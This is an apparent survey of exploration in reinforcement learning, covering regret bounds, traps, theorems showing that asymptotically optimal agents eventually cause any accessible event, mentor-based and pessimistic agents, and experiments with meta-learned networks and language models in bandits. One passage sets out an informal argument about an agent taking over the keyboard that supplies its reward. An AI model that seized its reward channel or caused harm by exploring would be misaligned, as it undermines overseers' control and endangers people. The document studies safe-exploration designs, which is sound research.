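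Hutter's heaven-and-hell example has two environments. In the first, action α leads to hell, where every reward is 0, and action β leads to heaven, where every reward is 1. In the second, α leads to heaven and β to hell. An agent that starts with α has no regret in the second environment, but its regret after m steps in the first is m, the largest possible. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that takes α with probability p has expected regret pm in the first environment and (1 − p)m in the second, which is at least m/2 in one of them. Leike uses the example to show that the general reinforcement learning problem isn't learnable in the usual sense, which requires regret to grow more slowly than m.

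Yet both other standards are trivial to meet here. If the two environments have equal prior weights, either first action has a value of 0.5 in the mixture, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. Every policy is also strongly asymptotically optimal, because once an agent is in hell, no policy can do better from there. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* therefore warns that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

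Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a common way of measuring regret has the same weakness. It divides time into episodes and compares the agent in each episode with a policy that acts optimally from the start of that episode. If an agent falls into a trap in the third episode, it has no regret in the fourth, because the comparison policy starts in the trap too. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve sublinear regret in this sense in wide enough classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

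### When the agent can undo its mistakes

The gap between asymptotic optimality and low regret closes in environments where mistakes become cheap to repair. Leike calls such an environment recoverable. Let π* be the optimal policy for an environment μ. Then μ is recoverable if

sup over π of | E_(π*)[V*(μ | hₜ)] − E_π[V*(μ | hₜ)] | → 0 as t grows.

The first expectation is the best value available at step t to an agent that has acted optimally so far. The second is the best value available to an agent that has followed some other policy π until then. The difference must go to zero even for the most destructive π. In the heaven-and-hell environment, it stays at 1.

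Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discount function. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 at every step, another gives nothing, and walking between them takes ten steps. An agent in the wrong room loses ten steps of reward, which lowers its best value by the following amounts.

| Discount function | Loss at step 10,000 | Loss at step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γₜ = 0.99ᵗ | 0.096 | 0.096 |
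| γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

The two rooms are recoverable under the second and third discounts, because the horizon grows and the ten-step walk becomes a negligible part of it. They aren't recoverable under geometric discounting, because the horizon stays the same length and the walk would have to get shorter over time. A bandit is recoverable under any discount, because no pull affects later ones.

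Leike proves that a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there and the discount function meets three conditions:

- Every step has a positive weight.
- The weights decrease over time.
- For every ε, the effective horizon grows more slowly than t.

For the proof, compare the agent with any rival policy that acts from the first step. Recoverability implies that, late enough, the agent's past mistakes no longer matter much, so the rival can expect hardly more discounted future reward than the agent. But regret counts undiscounted reward from the start. Leike therefore adds up the discounted comparisons from all the late steps, with weights chosen to cancel the discounting. If no rival is ahead by ε or more from step t₀ onwards, the regret after m steps is at most

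t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · Hₘ(ε),

where Hₘ(ε) is the effective horizon at step m. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, the bound is about 20,400 after a million steps, or 2% of the largest possible regret. As m grows, the first and last terms become negligible and the bound approaches ε per step. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the average regret goes to zero.

The theorem can fail if the discount function breaks any of the conditions. An agent has no reason to act well at a step with zero weight. If the weights go up and down, it may make mistakes that lose a lot of reward when the weights are low. If the horizon grows in proportion to t, it may keep exploring for a fixed share of its horizon, and so lose a fixed share of all the reward so far.

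Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class under such a discount. The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls a worthless lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has sublinear regret, losing only 20 units of reward in its first million steps, but it isn't asymptotically optimal in mean.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret, because it discounts future rewards. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 for 100 steps and then nothing, and the other gives 0.6 forever. With γ = 0.99, the first path has a normalized value of 0.63 and the second 0.6. The optimal policy therefore takes the first path, and after a million steps it has collected 599,900 less reward than it would have on the second.

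### Treasure in the trap

Asymptotic optimality can lead an agent into permanent traps. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore forever, and Leike notes that this includes exploring the traps, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the phrasing "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

Taken literally, this claim isn't true of every class with traps. In the heaven-and-hell pair, an agent that happens to choose heaven escapes the trap and is asymptotically optimal. For the claim to hold, the class must also contain environments in which the apparent trap leads to something better than the agent already has.

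The class of all computable environments does contain them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem of this kind for it. The theorem uses three definitions:

- A context is a set of histories that a program can recognise, such as those in which a robot is standing in front of a staircase.
- An event is anything that may or may not happen over the agent's infinite life, such as the robot falling down the stairs.
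- An event is accessible infinitely often if some context recurs forever and some computable plan, followed for a fixed number of steps from that context, causes the event with at least some fixed probability ε above zero.

If an event isn't accessible infinitely often, it becomes inaccessible. From some time on, there is no recurring, recognisable opportunity to bring it about with any fixed positive probability, however small.

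The theorem also assumes No Heaven, which means that the value of a policy in the true environment never approaches 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but it can't keep returning to situations in which it will get nearly the maximum reward for nearly all of its effective horizon.

Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the agent is only weakly optimal, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that no suitable context takes up a lasting share of all steps.

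### Why the agent tries everything

The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent follows every computable plan, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often from every context that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 at every step and often stands three steps from the edge of the staircase. A twin environment is identical until the robot rolls forward three times in a row from that spot, after which the reward is 1 forever. After two rolls forward in the twin, a third has a value of 1, while turning back and carrying on as usual has a value of 0.5. A strongly optimal robot can fall short by 0.5 only finitely often, so it can't roll two steps towards the edge and turn back infinitely often.

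The robot can't avoid the problem by never taking the first two steps, because other twins give the same prize for one step forward or for two. It therefore has to take the first step infinitely often, and likewise the first two steps and all three. One complete attempt isn't enough, because in further twins the prize comes only after the second attempt, or the third, or the thousandth. All these twins are computable, and the robot can't distinguish them from its true environment until it earns the prize.

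If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the probability that n separate attempts all fail to cause it is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the probability that the robot avoids the event in 10,000 attempts is less than one in 20,000, and over infinitely many attempts it is zero. The robot can therefore avoid the event forever only if it eventually runs out of opportunities to cause it.

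Agents with sublinear regret in ergodic processes were already well known to fall into traps when there are any. Cohen and colleagues consider their own result more substantial because it shows that asymptotically optimal agents fall into them too, even though asymptotic optimality is much less demanding and requires an agent only to do as well as it still can.

### What "destroyed or incapacitated" means

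The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". The agent counts as incapacitated if this event becomes inaccessible. The theorem holds for every event, so it doesn't depend on a particular definition of destruction. One could say that an agent is destroyed when all its future rewards are 0, or when its actions no longer affect what it observes. Cohen and colleagues also suggest having a person at a computer terminal read the history and judge whether the agent seems to have been destroyed.

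They leave the choice open because each simple definition has odd cases. For example, an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine after the original stops receiving rewards. On some views of personal identity, the agent would have survived.

"Incapacitated" is a strong word for the other outcome, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it doesn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself anyway. They have in mind an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, which could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing most of its other abilities. They mention that mental hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use for self-harm. But an agent in a well-protected laboratory would also count as incapacitated, although it might still do useful work, so the theorem is alarming only where destruction remains possible.

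The theorem covers every event, including harm to other people. A strongly optimal agent that keeps having chances to burn down a building will eventually do so.

Operators could apparently avoid the No Heaven assumption by promising the agent nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent that recognised the promise could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues reply that this would amount to freezing the agent's policy. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even when the assumption fails.

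A Bayesian agent can start out confident that falling down stairs earns no reward, just as someone ordering an unfamiliar dish is confident that it isn't poisonous. It does this by giving the twins very low prior weights. But if the agent is asymptotically optimal, a low weight only delays the attempt. The designer could remove the twins from the class altogether, but this requires knowing in advance which dangerous actions have no hidden benefit, which is easy for staircases and much harder for, say, an untested drug.

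One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous benefit and could never find out.

### Would Bayes-optimality be safer?

A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to try everything. Cohen and colleagues observe that AIXI may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and they call this reasonable in view of their theorem. That suggests choosing Bayes-optimality over asymptotic optimality.

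How much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends on its prior. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to "forever" and 0.25 to a switch at the first step. Trying the risky action once at the start then has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores early. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability of "forever" rises to at least 0.99, and another attempt is no longer worthwhile.

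Suppose the weight of "forever" is 0.95 instead. A failed attempt lowers the agent's value by at least 0.05, and a success raises it by at most 0.5. The expected loss is at least 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the expected gain is at most 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the agent never tries the risky action. Both agents are Bayes-optimal. With a dogmatic prior, a Bayes-optimal agent could even enter a trap because it expected a worse punishment for staying out.

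A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore stop exploring before it destroys itself, but it isn't guaranteed to stop at the right point. If someone can steer the agent towards situations where mistakes do less harm, the designer has good reason to use that help, whether or not the agent is Bayes-optimal. Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognise which dangers aren't worth investigating.

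### Delegating doubtful actions

In Kosoy's design, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place. The environment is a finite Markov decision process, and the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the process works and how the advisor behaves.

The agent works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis, as in Thompson sampling.
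2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If even one of them implies that the advisor would never take this action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees, including the advisor's choices, and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The method assumes that the advisor is what Kosoy calls "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes some long-term optimal action with a probability above ε. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe. As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, the check in the second step keeps it out of traps.

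This agent solves the heaven-and-hell problem by delegating once. Suppose it draws the hypothesis under which α leads to heaven. Under the other hypothesis, α leads to hell and the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes the right action, and from this the agent learns which environment it is in.

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy followed from the first step, so regret includes the full loss from falling into a trap. Let n be 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. The regret bound grows like n^(3/4), and the number of delegations typically grows no faster than n^(1/4). If n rises by a factor of 10,000, the regret bound rises by a factor of only 1,000, so the bound on regret per step falls tenfold. The bound on delegations rises by a factor of 10.

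Delegating every decision would not give this result. In a bandit problem no action is a trap, so an advisor who pulls arms at random is still ε-sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would do no better than random play, whereas Kosoy's agent learns to find the best arm.

The guarantee is weak for realistic horizons. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and mistakes that are easy to repair, the bound on the loss per step falls below 0.1 only when n exceeds about 500 billion, even if the unspecified constant in the formula is 1. The designer must also set the agent's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor. Kosoy expects that other kinds of bound are possible, such as bounds based on the number of states and actions.

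The method also evaluates an action by the state in which the advisor might take it. Cohen and colleagues point out that this can't be done in environments without a finite set of states. A complex environment hardly ever returns to the same state, and if its rules can change, an action that was once safe may become dangerous.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for general computable environments. It explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, and otherwise takes the Bayes-optimal action.

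The rule for deferring resembles Inq's. Mentee estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for one step, two steps, and so on, counting information about both the environment and the mentor's policy. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer.

Like Inq, Mentee has only a limited amount to learn, so its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. It eventually predicts accurately both its own reward, as every Bayesian agent does, and the reward the mentor's policy would collect. If it were earning less than the mentor would, it would notice and change its policy. With a bounded horizon, Mentee's long-run value is therefore at least the mentor's.

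The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. The proof requires only that the mentor's policy be one of the countably many that Mentee considers possible. This assumption is weaker than Kosoy's, but so is the guarantee, since Mentee may do no better than a mediocre mentor. Mentee may also never learn the results of actions that the mentor never takes.

The mentor acts, rather than watching and intervening, because people avoid many dangers without being able to recognise them. A dangerous sequence of actions may be so long and unusual that no mentor would ever carry it out, but a mentor who saw an agent halfway through it might not realise anything was wrong.

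Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid world with reward dispensers and traps. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into a trap. They had no mentor, so the test shows the value of having one more than the quality of Mentee's rule for asking for help.

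Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's behaviour, but the agent as a whole has no safety guarantee. When it acts on its own, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward, and a mistaken generalisation can lead it into a trap.

### Assuming the worst

A second agent, introduced by Cohen and Hutter (2020) in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addresses this gap by replacing the Bayes-optimal action with a cautious one. The designer chooses a number β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent lists its hypotheses about the environment from most to least probable, stopping when their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the listed environments.

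Suppose a familiar lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to an environment in which a new lever gives a reward of 1 forever, and 0.1 to one in which pulling the new lever ends all reward. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the new lever because its expected value is 0.9. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 also pulls it, because the first environment's probability exceeds β and the agent's list includes only that environment. With β = 0.95, the list includes both environments, so the new lever's worst-case value is 0 and the agent stays with the familiar one.

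To decide whether to defer, the agent samples an environment and a mentor policy from its current beliefs and calculates the value of that policy in that environment. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is 0. In the example, suppose the agent with β = 0.95 is sure that its mentor would keep pulling the new lever, and draws the random amount uniformly between 0 and 2. It samples the favourable environment with probability 0.9, and the difference in value is then 0.5. The random amount is below 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the agent defers with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. If the mentor pulls the new lever and gets a reward, the agent learns that the lever is safe.

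Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among those the agent considers, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the agent's value in the long run is at least the mentor's.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and suppose that a program could detect it within limits on time and memory that the designer sets. The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time is at most

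(1 − β) / (c · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The constant c compares the weight of μ with that of a copy in which E ends all reward. The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it.

Until E happens, experience never reduces the copy's weight relative to μ, as with the punishing copies in the dogmatic prior. While the copy is on the agent's list, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks a different action if it can and otherwise defers to the mentor. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids the punished actions only if the dogmatic prior gives the punishing copies nearly all the weight, whereas a pessimistic agent avoids causing E even if the copy has very little weight, provided that β is high enough to include it.

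In practice, β may have to be extremely high. If μ has a prior weight of 0.01 and the copy has a thousandth of that, keeping the probability of causing E below 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for an initial period, which could raise the weight of μ considerably. If it rose to 0.5, β = 0.999995 would be enough.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent won't set off a new kind of disaster, but it also won't be the first to do something new and beneficial that is equally easy to detect. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues implies that a limitation like this is unavoidable. If the mentor never causes E, the opportunity to cause it keeps recurring, and the No Heaven assumption holds, then an agent that never causes E can't be strongly asymptotically optimal.

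A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads pays 1 and tails pays 0.5. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. They also expect, based on an informal argument, that a 99% pessimistic agent would outperform a human mentor on many real tasks. Such an agent can exploit any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real given the evidence, and they believe that people overlook such patterns very often.

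Cohen and Hutter offer another informal argument about an agent that could seize control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the rewards at a keyboard. The agent can't tell whether its reward depends on what someone types or on how satisfied the operator is, since the two have always agreed. A Bayes-optimal agent might take over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities expects little from taking over, because it would get no reward if the operator's satisfaction is what counts. Cohen and Hutter don't regard this as settled, and say reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

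The pessimistic agent is practical to compute only when its set of possible environments is very simple. Like Mentee's, its reward guarantee is asymptotic, so neither design gives a useful limit on how long the agent will depend on its mentor.

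## Exploration in trained agents, 2019 to 2026

Most of the agents described so far require too much computation for all but very small problems. Training a neural network on many tasks is a more practical way to get an agent that adapts to new tasks of the same kind. If training succeeds completely, the network is a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior is the mix of training tasks.

Researchers call this method memory-based meta-learning. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe the training as a loop:

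1. Draw a task at random from a fixed distribution, without telling the network which task it is.
2. Clear the network's memory and let it act for a set number of steps.
3. After many such episodes, adjust the network's weights to increase its average total reward.

After training, the weights stay fixed. In a new task, the network can adapt only through its memory, which carries information from one step to the next.

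### From average return to Bayes-optimality

Suppose task ν comes up with probability w(ν). Over many episodes, the average return of a policy π approaches the sum, over all tasks ν, of w(ν) times its expected return in ν. By linearity, this sum is the policy's value in the mixture ξ, so training for average return searches for the policy with the highest value in ξ.

Among training episodes with the same history h, the share from task ν is the posterior weight w(ν | h). The action that yields the most reward on average after h is therefore the one a Bayesian would choose, so the network never has to calculate a posterior.

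For example, suppose a designer trains a network on the earlier problem with machines A and B, using long episodes and γ = 0.9. In some episodes, losses on B eventually outnumber wins by two, and B is good in only one in 17 of those episodes. A network that kept playing B then would earn less on average, so training would make the network stop. It would therefore abandon B permanently in some episodes where B is good, as the Bayes-optimal player does.

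Ortega and colleagues also explain how to train a Thompson sampling agent on the same tasks by changing the training signal. An expert who knows the current task supplies the best action at each step, and the network learns to predict the expert's choice from its own history. It then acts by sampling an action from its predictions. In the same position, this network would play B about one time in 17 and would never stop checking it. But the method requires the designer to know the best policy for every training task.

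### A test on small tasks

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits with a discount factor of 0.95. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the team trained ten networks on each task from different random starting weights.

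Over 500 test episodes per task, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents. The ten networks differed early in training but converged on the same behavior. For the bandit tasks, the team compared average rewards, so a difference in behavior that rarely affects reward would hardly show up. Their Bayesian agent for these tasks also used Gittins indices, which are exactly optimal only when play never ends.

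The team then examined the networks' memories. In a bandit with two win-or-lose arms, a Bayesian needs only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm. There are about 275 billion possible histories before the last pull of a 20-step episode, but only 8,855 possible sets of these counts over the whole episode. The team trained a second network to translate the first one's memory into the Bayesian agent's state, and the translated states led to nearly the same behavior. Translation in the other direction was less accurate. The team suspects that the networks store details a Bayesian would discard, such as the order of heads and tails.

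*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) applied meta-learning to data sources whose statistics change over time. It also describes an experiment in which Kirsch and colleagues created up to 2²⁴ tasks, about 17 million, by scrambling the images and labels in one collection of handwritten digits. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) proposed meta-learning as a way to build models of human thinking, because it can produce Bayes-optimal learners without a hand-written Bayesian model.

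### Training for caution or boldness

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected reward alone, so it is indifferent between a certain payoff of 0, an even chance of winning or losing 1, and a box of marbles with unknown payoffs whose expected payoff under its prior is 0. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues changed the training process to produce agents that distinguish between these options.

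The simulator makes an agent averse to risk by drawing several possible next states and favouring those the agent values less. The agent then learns to value an option at approximately its mean payoff minus a multiple of its variance. If that multiple is 1, an even chance of winning or losing 1 has a value of −1, so the agent prefers a certain payoff of 0. Favouring the states the agent values more makes it seek risk.

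For unknown payoffs, Grau-Moya and colleagues train several networks separately on familiar tasks. The networks' estimates agree on these tasks but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. Another network then learns how to act on the estimates. If disagreement usually came before low rewards in training, this network learns to act cautiously in new situations, and if it came before high rewards, to act boldly. They report that their agents acquired both kinds of sensitivity in simple decision experiments.

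They also point out that an agent averse only to the unknown acts like a Bayes-optimal one once it has learned the payoffs. But a cautious agent that always picks the familiar box never sees a marble from the other, so it may never learn that box's payoffs. A bold agent would open the unfamiliar box, but neither training method guarantees asymptotic optimality.

### Language models in bandit problems

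A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can play a bandit if we give it the results so far and ask for its next choice. According to *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in 2024 that language models often exploited known rewards and explored too little, though certain prompts improved the performance of models such as GPT-4. The argument about average return is no reason to expect better exploration, because predicting text doesn't train a model to maximise reward.

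*TextBandit* (2025) tested four small models and had them answer without first writing out their reasoning. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, Qwen3-8B 37.5%, Llama-3.1-8B 31.6% and Phi-2 25.4%. The models tended to settle on an arm that had given reasonably good rewards, even if another was better. Qwen3-8B's low score may partly reflect the format, since it kept trying to reason when the test called for a short answer. *TextBandit* compares the models' approach to Thompson sampling, but a Thompson sampling agent keeps trying any arm that still has a fair chance of being the best.

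Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to play five-armed bandits. In their main setting, each arm's average payout was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each pull added noise with variance 1. Training episodes lasted 50 pulls and test episodes lasted 300. The prompt gave each arm's number of pulls and average reward so far.

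They used four training methods. One rewarded the model with the payouts, and another with a score for the chosen arm's true quality. The other two taught it to follow an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, one by rewarding it for making the same choices as the rule and the other by having it imitate worked UCB calculations. The table shows the larger model's results over 64 test episodes, alongside those of three standard rules.

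| Player | Average reward, first 50 pulls | Pulls of the best arm, all 300 | Pulls of the arm with the highest average so far, all 300 | Episodes that never used the best arm from pull 50 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.91 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 2 |
| Model before training | 0.55 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 |
| Trained on payouts | 0.81 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 1 |
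| Trained on true arm quality | 0.84 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 2 |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 0.92 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 5 |
| Trained on UCB calculations | 0.92 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 |

All four methods improved the model's average reward, but they also produced episodes in which it stopped pulling the best arm for about the last 250 pulls. The untrained model never did this, but it explored poorly, spreading its pulls so widely that it earned much less reward than any of the trained versions.

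The counts are small, so even with no cases in 64 episodes, the untrained model's true rate could still be as high as 4.6% at the 95% confidence level. An agent that drops an arm for 250 pulls may also return to it later. UCB always returns to an arm eventually, yet it dropped one for that long in two episodes. The smaller model didn't improve when Chen and colleagues trained it on true arm quality, though it did learn from UCB. All the models in these two studies are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe the largest models of 2026.

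### Greed or Bayes-optimal stopping

A Bayes-optimal player sometimes abandons good arms too, so these episodes don't by themselves show that training made the model too greedy. A direct test would compare the model with the Bayes-optimal policy for the same game, but the table doesn't include that policy.

The Bayes-optimal policy for a 50-pull game earns at least as much on average as any other rule, including UCB. The model trained on payouts earned 0.81 per pull in the first 50, against 0.91 for UCB. Unless the gap is due to chance, training hadn't made this model Bayes-optimal. In those 50 pulls, the model chose the arm with the highest average less often than UCB did, so greed doesn't explain the gap.

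The model that learned to match UCB's choices is more likely to be greedy. UCB adds a bonus of 0.5·√(log t / N) to an arm's average, where t is the total number of pulls and N is the number of pulls of that arm. In the reasoning it writes before choosing, the trained model almost always gives a different bonus, a constant times √(log(N + 1)/N). If the constant is also 0.5, an arm with three pulls has the following bonuses.

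| Pulls overall | Bonus in UCB | Bonus in the model's version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.07 | 0.34 |

Unlike UCB's bonus, the model's bonus for an arm doesn't grow while the arm goes unplayed, so an unlucky start can lead the model to abandon that arm permanently. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a flawed shortcut that favors exploitation.

But an arm's Gittins index doesn't grow while the arm goes unpulled either, since it depends only on that arm's own record. The form of the model's rule therefore doesn't distinguish greedy behavior from Bayes-optimal stopping. One would have to check whether the bonus is the right size, or whether the model explores more when it knows that more pulls remain. The sample prompt in Chen and colleagues' paper doesn't include the number of pulls remaining.

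Other evidence suggests that the model is greedy. When it departs from its own formula, it picks the arm with the highest average more than 86% of the time. The training reward also encourages greedy choices. Late in an episode, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the highest average, so a model can match most of UCB's choices without learning when to explore.

Acting greedily also loses little reward in short episodes. In the first 50 pulls, the greedy rule earned as much as UCB, although it dropped the best arm in a quarter of the episodes. Even over 300 pulls, it earned 1.01 per pull against UCB's 1.04. The data suggest that the model that matched UCB's choices was acting greedily rather than stopping exploration Bayes-optimally, but they aren't conclusive. For the model trained on payouts, they show only that it fell short of Bayes-optimality.

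### Paying an agent to explore

Designers can also encourage exploration by adding a bonus, often called an intrinsic reward, to the agent's usual reward. They might give it for observations the agent has rarely seen, for surprises or for changes in the agent's beliefs. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, asked whether an agent that maximises such a reward collects the most useful evidence available. Several common intrinsic rewards fail this test in one simple environment.

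The environment is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes:

- In inspection mode, the machine reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays off.
- In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this. Its display stays on and responds to the agent's buttons with a digit of the agent's choice and a random colour.

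The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, and it already knows the rule that controls the display. Play therefore gives the agent endless variety but no new information about the display.

Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores at least as well as another if the first policy's records can be used to simulate the second's. The simulation may use random numbers, and the first policy may take as long as it needs to collect data, but the same simulation procedure must work in every possible world, to any desired accuracy.

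Inspection is strictly better than play by this standard, because an agent that inspects can simulate play but not the reverse. The inspecting agent knows how the display works and hears the same alarm. For the agent that plays, an alarm that has been silent may still ring later, however long the silence, so any procedure it uses to produce the startup answer will be wrong with probability one half or more in at least one world.

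The following table shows the choice that maximises each reward. The result for the count bonus holds for a fixed number of steps, at least 64, and the other results hold for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

| Reward | What it pays for | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Observations the agent has rarely seen | Play |
| Surprise | Observations the agent thought unlikely | Play |
| Empowerment | The ability to influence a later observation | Play |
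| Information gain | Changes in the agent's beliefs about the world | Inspect |

The count bonus is 1/√n for the nth appearance of an observation. Inspecting produces a long run of identical blanks, which earns a total of about 20 over 100 steps. Playing and always pressing the same button earns about 30, because the colours keep changing. The surprise reward stays at one bit for each random colour. Empowerment rewards the agent for keeping control of the digit, even though the agent already knows what the buttons do.

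Information gain, which BayesExp and Inq use to choose their explorations, works here, but similar rewards can fail elsewhere. Viteri and colleagues give an example with four unknown bits. One option reveals all four at once, while the other reveals only three, one at a time. If the reward for each observation is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first option gives 1.875 and the second gives 1 per bit, for a total of 3. The agent therefore chooses the option that teaches it less. The information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, so an agent rewarded for information gain chooses the first.

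Even an agent that maximizes information gain no longer prefers inspection if it doesn't discount and never stops. Under the paper's prior, both modes eventually yield two bits on average, because a player also learns from the alarm's silence. If the alarm has had ten chances to ring and stayed silent, the player gives a later alarm a probability of only about 0.1%. A Bayesian would say that skipping inspection loses very little in the end. Viteri and colleagues consider skipping it a serious failure because their standard, like asymptotic optimality, counts every world equally, however unlikely.

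Total information gain provably rewards every strict improvement in exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds and each has positive prior weight. A score that does this for any class of worlds can also be constructed, but no general algorithm can compute it. In 22 small test cases, an objective based on the same idea did better than a standard belief-based reward 18 times and worse twice. An earlier test produced no wins, and the researchers don't claim that the objective is better in general.

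The results concern policies that maximise the intrinsic reward exactly and receive no other reward. Designers usually also want the agent to do a task, and a large enough task reward could outweigh the intrinsic reward from the display. A learning algorithm may also discover useful things during training that the final policy would never seek out.

### Resets, rare tasks and deployment

The theory of Bayes-optimal agents assumes a single endless interaction with the environment, but a network trains over many short episodes. If it falls into a simulated trap, it loses the rest of that episode and then starts a new one. After enough failures, it can learn to avoid a trap without a mentor, provided that the training tasks include a similar one.

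However, training itself requires exploration, because a network that stops trying an action too early may learn a policy worse than the Bayes-optimal one. Ortega and colleagues therefore start with random actions and gradually shift towards those with the highest estimated value. They note that designers usually find a good schedule for this shift by trial and error.

A finite training run may also leave out rare tasks. If a task has a weight of one in ten million, there is a 61% chance that it never appears in five million episodes. Omitting such a task hardly affects average reward, but it can prevent the network from being asymptotically optimal.

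Orseau's theorem doesn't apply directly to these networks, because their training tasks cover only a tiny part of the class of all computable environments. Training for 20 steps also doesn't determine what a network will do after a million. The bandit networks of Mikulik and colleagues still worked well at 30 steps, but the theory doesn't guarantee this. Their experiments also showed that networks with too little memory perform much worse, and an agent with a long life may need to remember much more than a few counts.

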